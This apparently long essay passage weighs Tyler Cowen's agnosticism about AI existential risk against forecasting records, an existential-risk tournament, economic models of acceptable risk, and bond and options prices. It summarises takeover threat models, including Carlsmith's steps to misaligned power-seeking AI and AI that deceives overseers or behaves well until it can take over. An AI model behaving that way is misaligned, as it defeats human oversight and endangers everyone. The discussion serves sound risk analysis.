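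Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon afterwards joined OpenAI's alignment team, accepted Cowen's request for historical reasoning and compared AGI to nuclear weapons. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he treats AGI as the most powerful weapon ever built, because its owner could set the equivalent of 100 million of the world's best researchers to work on a bioweapon. He agrees with Cowen that America must stay ahead of China, and also concludes that AGI's builders must be able to control it. He recalls that stray geese nearly triggered American early-warning systems during the Cold War. In a better-known case, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged without proof that it was a false alarm.

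People can learn from near-accidents about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Near-accidents suggest what to work on, but not how likely the catastrophe is, since each one is evidence both that equipment fails and that somebody caught the failure. Aschenbrenner says nobody has a convincing technical plan for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and he would spend billions of dollars on finding one. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over the next 20 years and expected people to solve the problem. Like Cowen, he wouldn't put much weight on any specific scenario, so a person can share that part of Cowen's agnosticism and still want much more work on safety.

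### How well people have forecast AI

Aschenbrenner also complains about Cowen's record. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, said that AGI could come soon. Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt and, in Aschenbrenner's paraphrase, that we could never predict such a thing. AI then advanced quickly. Aschenbrenner argues that the people who predicted this, including several who built GPT-3, are the same people who now worry about controlling AI. He admits that he underestimated progress too, and that Cowen stressed the importance of AI in a 2013 book.

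A few people will be right about anything by luck, so a fairer test scores many forecasters on many questions. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) does this for the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

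Todd also scored his own forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The largest miss was in mathematics research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one on that list in September 2026.

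Other reviews of AI forecasts found less one-sided errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some people expected too much progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace it predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

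Some forecasters also learn from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

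People can therefore predict what AI will be able to do a year or two ahead, some of them quite well. Cowen could reply that this is the short term, where he already allows for imperfect prediction. A longer forecast is a harder test for his critics. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year description of the world up to 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that most of its technical predictions came true, including that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents. The forecast was also close on the size of the largest training run of 2024. But Kokotajlo was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological zones.

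This is good evidence for a limited version of Cowen's view. A printer in 1450 might have predicted cheap books without foreseeing the Reformation. Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend partly on a technical question, whether training gives AI systems dangerous aims, and partly on a political one, how governments and companies respond. Kokotajlo's record is a reason to trust the technical part of these forecasts more.

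### The existential risk tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 superforecasters and experts, who made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers offered prizes for good written reasons. For the distant questions, they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, because they couldn't wait until 2100 to check accuracy.

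Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks. This is limited support for the optimists, because the superforecasters did well at this task by being good at predicting one another.

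According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical. Readers also noted that in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Experts are probably less easily swayed by the format of a question, but the survey result makes it hard to treat the 0.38% estimate as a measurement.

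By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later happened. MATH is a test of mathematics, MMLU of general knowledge and QuALITY of reading.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
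|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would miss all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

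The institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. This may be because extinction by 2100 requires both that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time and that it then kills everyone. Accurate forecasts of test scores are evidence of skill at judging how likely the first is, but very little evidence of skill at judging the second.

A follow-up survey helps to separate disagreement about when AGI will arrive from disagreement about what it would do. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. For the experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. So if the superforecasters were wrong only about timing, correcting the mistake would roughly quadruple their estimate, but they would still be far less worried than the experts. The remaining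 difference is about what AGI would do, which no benchmark result has tested.

Superforecasters tend to expect little change, which makes them accurate on most questions. In the tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did well because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that didn't occur. The same habit failed badly on AI progress. Forecasters of human extinction face another choice of reference class, since they can group it with unlikely events that don't occur or with AI progress. Better forecasters won't necessarily help. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI systems now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds.

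### Acting early or waiting for trouble

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". It says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could bring an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". It mentions risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI now, and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people and benefits society. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) names Cowen among the signatories.

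Cowen's signature doesn't contradict his earlier post, since the statement doesn't mention extinction and he has always supported some work on making AI safer. But "steer" is an odd word for a radical agnostic to endorse, because people can't steer without some idea of where they are going. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

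John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied on X: "You must be kidding." He was glad that policymakers had not steered the steam engine, and he thought they had destroyed nuclear power by steering it. In an interview with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he complained that the signatories admit they don't know what AI will do but want to direct it anyway. He would deal with problems "in real time if and when" they appear, as people did with aircraft. Early aeroplanes were dangerous, but no regulator told Orville Wright where to put the flaps. He added that economists should first identify a market failure and then explain how regulation would fix it. Cowen had made a similar argument in 2023, but he signed the statement that Cochrane was criticising.

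Cochrane is convincing about jobs, which were his main subject. Weavers lost wages to mechanical looms, but textile jobs increased and clothes became cheaper. A government that had tried to prevent the losses might have prevented the gains too. But his method works only if the first serious failure leaves people able to respond, and if they respond faster than the harm spreads. Aviation met both conditions, because a crash kills hundreds of people at most and investigators can study the wreckage before the next one.

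Nuclear technology is a harder case for Cowen than he allows. He may be right that vague fears held back nuclear power for a generation and greatly harmed the climate. But governments also acted early to limit nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few years later, and the number is still below ten. The treaty was probably only part of the reason, but few people would say that governments should have waited for trouble. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps the call for study but, instead of steering, would build the capacity to respond quickly. One reader objected that institutions may be unable to catch up with a system that moves faster than they can understand it.

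### Whether anyone can slow AI down

Cochrane's examples are also relevant to Cowen's claim that stasis is not an option. Cochrane complains that Europe shut out genetically modified crops for a generation and that China abandoned its great ocean-going ships in the 1400s. If he is right, governments can stop a technology within their own borders for a long time. He thinks America could slow AI in the same way, but China would continue developing it.

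Cowen doubts that an international agreement could solve this, and Aschenbrenner largely agrees. Aschenbrenner argues that an arms-control agreement is stable only if a cheater can't easily overtake everyone else. The American and Soviet cuts that began in the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would have gained little. A halt to AI would be unstable because better algorithms and chips make powerful models cheaper every year, so a rogue developer could soon pass the leading companies if they stopped. He also thought that the six-month pause some people proposed in 2023 would gain much less than six months, because companies would spend it preparing a larger training run.

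But Aschenbrenner rejected Cowen's choice between stasis and taking the plunge. He wanted companies to let independent auditors test powerful models and to hold back any that had catastrophic capabilities and failed the safety checks. He also thought a pause might make sense later, if there were credible evidence of imminent danger and the time could be used for better safety research. Opinion inside the companies has since moved in this direction. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies asking for an international effort to build tools for managing the speed of AI development.

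A single company could also slow down without an agreement. Suppose a leading company delayed training its next model by two months and spent the time on security and alignment. Its rivals would carry on, so if they were close behind, dangerous capabilities would arrive only a little later, as Cowen would expect.

But the usual objection to a delay would also be weaker. A delay that hardly postponed the dangers would hardly postpone the benefits, and China would gain little on America while other American companies kept going. The delay would then be worthwhile if the company's researchers used the two months well. If all the leading companies slowed down together, they would postpone both the dangers and the benefits by more, and Aschenbrenner's worry about a rogue developer would then apply.

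## What formal models and market prices show

Cowen has also asked people who worry about AI for a formal model of how the catastrophe would happen and for an investment that would pay off if they are right. Economists trust both kinds of evidence.

### The challenge to build a model

On the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, EconTalk, Cowen said in May 2023 that he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world would end. Covid and climate change have many models, whose assumptions anyone can examine and test against data. After some 20 years of serious discussion about AI, he said, "there isn't a single model done". The episode's description, which Cowen reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, says he thinks people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state power over a risk that is far from certain.

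*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* drew several replies. One reader had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses when AI becomes better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing AI. By the reader's account, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence. That seems right, because the collapse follows from an assumption about how fast deception improves.

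Another reader thought any such mathematics would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows which technical paths lead to AGI or what goals it would have. The phrase comes from Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, which criticised economists for imitating the physical sciences. The objection is awkward for Cowen, who had appealed to Hayek two months earlier. If the future is as unforeseeable as Cowen says, nobody could build a good model of AI catastrophe even if a catastrophe were coming, so the lack of a model is not reassuring.

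A third commenter imagined someone ten million years ago asking for a tested model of the danger that chimpanzees' descendants would pose to ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extend. An observer could have predicted the danger only by imagining that apes would invent weapons. People did reach the Americas, and hunting probably helped to wipe out the giant sloths. So a danger can be real even when there is no data to show it. But the observer could have imagined a thousand other stories about sloths, nearly all of them false, and would have needed some way to choose among them.

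In August 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander offered a more serious answer, "A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk". It builds on a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
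| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%. The 2023 version lets users replace his figures with ranges or other people's estimates and see how much the result changes. This helps people find out where they disagree, but each probability is still somebody's judgement. One reader guessed that Cowen would want a model closer to economics, in which AI companies, governments and the AI systems themselves all respond to incentives. Another replied that even climate researchers ask experts how governments would respond to waves of refugees, because no equation could predict this.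 Covid models likewise predicted infections better than public behaviour.

### The errors in *AI 2027*

Two years later, in the Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), Cowen praised a long critique of the modelling behind the *AI 2027* scenario by a blogger called titotal. The scenario's forecast relied on time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The forecast gave about 40% probability to a curve on which this length becomes infinite within a few years, whatever its starting point.

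Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months

This sum does not depend on the starting length. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work would also reach infinity in 50 months, so the result comes almost entirely from the assumption about doubling times. Titotal also found that a simple curve with three parameters fitted the past data just as well and gave very different predictions.

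Cowen thought this vindicated his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". The criticism of the curve is sound, but the faulty model forecast when AI would become very capable, not whether it would then kill anyone. Actual progress has also been only moderately slower than in the scenario, so its writers' judgement was better than their equations. A journal's referees might have caught the errors before publication, but a blogger caught them within about two months, faster than most economics journals would have.

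### What the economists' models take as given

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, published "The A.I. Dilemma" in 2024. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to use AI before stopping. During those years, consumption grows by 10% a year, and each year brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Afterwards, consumption stays constant and the extinction risk ends.

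Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

g/δ > v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, which is higher than v, so society should start. As people grow richer, v rises because they have more to lose and an extra purchase means less to them. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

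How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
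| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Economists regard all three values of γ as reasonable. The answer is also very sensitive to the risk. Raising it from 1% to 2% a year lowers g/δ to 5, which is already below 6, so society should never start, even in the case where it would otherwise have continued for 40 years.

Jones also considers AI that makes people almost infinitely rich. Even this would justify only a limited risk of extinction when γ is 2, because well-being then has a ceiling, and on Jones's scale people today are at 6 out of a possible 7. If consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI and people discount the future by 2% a year, they should accept a risk of only about 7% in exchange for infinite wealth. But if half of that discount reflects a yearly death rate of 1%, and AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 30%. Jones's own results are similar.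 The acceptable risk is higher because people would be risking their lives to gain longer ones, and longer lives don't lose their value as quickly as extra possessions do.

Cowen's case for going ahead is therefore much stronger if AI cures diseases than if it only makes people rich. But the discount rate matters too, and Cowen argued in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that we should not discount the well-being of future generations. Lowering the discount rate in the example from 2% to 0.1% reduces the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7% to 0.7%, because ordinary growth would eventually bring most of the benefit anyway.

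Jones's model takes the risk parameter δ as an input and shows which values would justify going ahead, so it doesn't estimate the probability of doom. An agnostic who can say only that the total risk is between 1% and 33% can't use the table to decide, because the acceptable risks fall within the same range.

Jones's 2025 paper, "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?", is more useful to such a person. He estimates that America gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year. If safety spending could remove only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth $1,000 a year per person, or a little over 1% of GDP. Jones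 concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justifiable even without counting future generations.

Jones also uses the probability of doom as an input, but the conclusion holds even when that probability is quite low. Jones must also assume how much the money would reduce the danger, and an agnostic may know as little about that as about the probability of doom. If researchers have no idea how to make AI safer, a large budget could achieve very little.

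Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion in "The Economics of p(doom)" (2025). They compare scenarios that range from extreme abundance to extinction after a misaligned AI takes over, and work out how a typical person would weigh them. They find that even a small probability of extinction justifies spending heavily on safety, and that in some cases the person would prefer that nobody build such AI.

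Growiec says that journals rejected the paper seven times without sending it to reviewers. When one did send it out, a referee objected that its probabilities were "highly subjective" and lacked empirical support. Growiec replied that measuring them would require a record of past cases in which AI had wiped out humanity, and that the main result doesn't depend on any particular probability. Cowen's demand for peer review is therefore harder to meet than it sounds, although Jones published his first paper in a leading journal.

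### What interest rates would show

In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to find out what investors believe without asking anyone for a model of doom. They looked at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. In a standard economic model,

r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's preference for having things sooner, h is the yearly probability of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption. Jones's γ appears again, here measuring how much people dislike consuming much more at one time than at another. People have less reason to save if they expect to become rich or die soon, so they demand a higher interest rate before they will lend.

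A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is a yearly risk of about 1.05% (0.9895¹⁰ ≈ 0.9), which should raise the real interest rate by about one percentage point. If AI instead raised growth from 2% to 30% a year and γ were 1, the rate should rise by 28 points. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low at the time, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets expected neither extinction nor explosive growth soon.

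Someone who expects extinction can bet on it by borrowing now, spending the money and never repaying it, although people often object that such a bet is pointless because nobody can spend the winnings. If enough people borrowed for this reason, interest rates would rise. But the gain is modest for anyone with a moderate p(doom). If someone borrows $100,000 for ten years at 5%, the debt grows to $163,000. With a 10% chance that nobody is alive to collect it, the expected repayment is $147,000, equivalent to a rate of 3.9%. Few people would change their plans to save about one percentage point, and most could not borrow at rates as low as the government's anyway.

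Professional investors can bet against long-term bonds and profit before any disaster, as soon as others begin to share their fears. If the yield on a 30-year bond with no interim payments rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about a quarter. But a fund manager who makes this bet because of Yudkowsky's arguments may lose money for years and get fired. If few traders have thought about AI risk, or if the ones who have thought about it control little money, bond prices will contain almost no information about it.

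Interest rates also can't distinguish an expected disaster from an expected boom. Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, quoted a message on X which argued that bond rates would "go to the moon" if AI had to end in one or the other. Lenders would not accept 5% if they expected either never to be repaid or to miss a surge in share prices. Suppose a lender sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and a 40% chance of a boom that makes the repayment trivial. The loan then has only a 50% chance of being worth having, so the lender should want almost seven extra percentage points a year. The figure would be the same if the two probabilities were reversed.

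Rates near 5% are too low to include a seven-point premium. They are fairly good evidence that investors as a group don't see a 50% chance of either kind of transformation within ten years. But almost every kind of forecaster has underestimated AI progress, and investors may have too.

In "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In theory, long-term yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or greater danger. Instead, they fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. The result is hard to reconcile with growing alarm among investors. But the study covered a limited number of releases, other news moved bonds in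 the same weeks, and a release that impresses the public may disappoint investors who expected more.

Long-term rates have since risen sharply around the world, but the rise may not be the signal that Chow and his colleagues described. In Freedom Frequency's *What Surging Interest Rates Are Telling Us*, John Cochrane (2026) considers whether the cause is persistent inflation, tighter Federal Reserve policy, concern about government debt or a return to normal after two unusual decades. Any of these could easily hide a one-point effect from the risk of extinction.

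### Cowen's challenge to investors

In August 2026 Cowen asked why people who fear AI don't bet on a crash. He recommends put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. If that fixed price is far below the market price, the option is cheap and usually expires worthless, but it pays a lot if shares collapse. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these options and treating the money as an insurance premium if there is no crash.

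Tom Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a smaller chance that it will kill everyone. Betting on a crash, he argues, would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replies that an investor can keep shares and also buy put options, and that most bad scenarios would involve earlier disasters in which the puts would pay off. If markets are bad at pricing such risks, the puts are a bargain. He suspects that the worriers don't buy them because, deep down, they know that "it really won't be that bad after all".

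Some people who worry about AI doom told Cowen that no earlier disasters would occur, because AI would control all infrastructure before people noticed anything wrong. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen calls this absurd, though not strictly contradictory. The people who say it have already noticed something wrong, so he asks why nobody else would notice as the evidence grew. This is a good reply to anyone who expects years of worsening incidents, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a capable AI would behave well until it could take over. Such a person expects the evidence to stay ambiguous, and may hold the view for theoretical reasons that most traders reject.

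Whether the puts are worth buying also depends on their payout and the yearly chance of a crash. Suppose a one-year put pays 30 times its price if AI causes a crash, and nothing otherwise. It breaks even when the chance of such a crash is one in 30, or 3.3%, a year. A p(doom) of 30% over 20 years is about 1.8% a year. If half of the routes to doom include a crash in time to collect, the chance of a payout is 0.9% a year, and the put is a bad bet. For someone with a p(doom) of 80% within ten years, the chance of a payout is about 7% a year, so the put is worth buying.

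Both people should add the chance of AI disasters from which markets and humanity would recover. Either might also pay somewhat more than the break-even price, because money is especially useful in a crash. Given these figures, Cowen's challenge is fair for people who expect doom soon, but it is a weak test of the sincerity of someone with a moderate p(doom) and a long horizon.

Yglesias thinks the challenge misunderstands what the worriers believe. They expect AI to become transformative very quickly, and they see a significant chance that it then kills everyone. That risk is the reason for their policies, but the expectation of rapid change matters more to an investor. The investment advice he has received from them was mostly optimistic. They suggested buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, getting a job at Anthropic for the stock, or buying call options on index funds, which pay off if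 the market soars. In financial terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He admits it is "a little embarrassing" for them to be so hard to tell apart from the optimists.

Cowen had already called such investments easy bets, since people who buy shares usually earn a normal return even if their theory is wrong. He is right that profits on Nvidia are not evidence of doom. Those profits do support the worriers' belief that AI would advance quickly, and Yglesias's account explains why people who also fear doom would bet mostly on fast progress. But someone who expects either a boom or a disaster could buy both calls and puts, so Cowen's and Yglesias's advice is compatible.

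### Whether an agnostic can trust prices

Cowen has applied the same approach to computer security, where some people who worry about AI expect early trouble. *Callum Williams on cybersecurity prices* (Cowen 2026) quotes Williams, an economics journalist, who found that security firms' share prices had swung less recently than in 2020 to 2023, and nobody had linked those earlier swings to existential risk. Cowen welcomes this as "concrete and scientific" evidence, but calls it "hardly the final word" and says he is more pessimistic than the prices indicate.

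His caution is sensible, because these share prices are an ambiguous measure of danger. More attacks increase demand for security firms' products, while AI that finds and fixes flaws cheaply may take away their customers. Prices could stay steady because little is happening or because two large effects cancel out.

Cowen's interest in prices fits with his admiration for Hayek, who argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that prices spread scattered knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing which mine has closed. This works because somebody knows about the mine and trades on that knowledge. If nobody can foresee the long-term results of AI, as Cowen holds, traders have no such knowledge to act on, and a calm market is no evidence that the results will be good. Calm prices can be evidence of long-term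 safety only if some people can foresee those results, which would mean radical agnosticism is wrong.

Cowen can avoid the contradiction in two ways. He can use the market only to test other people's consistency, by asking why they don't act on forecasts they claim to believe. An agnostic can ask that without trusting prices. Or he can rely on prices only for short-term forecasts. A calm market would then be modest evidence against a large AI disaster soon, and against later catastrophes that would begin with one.
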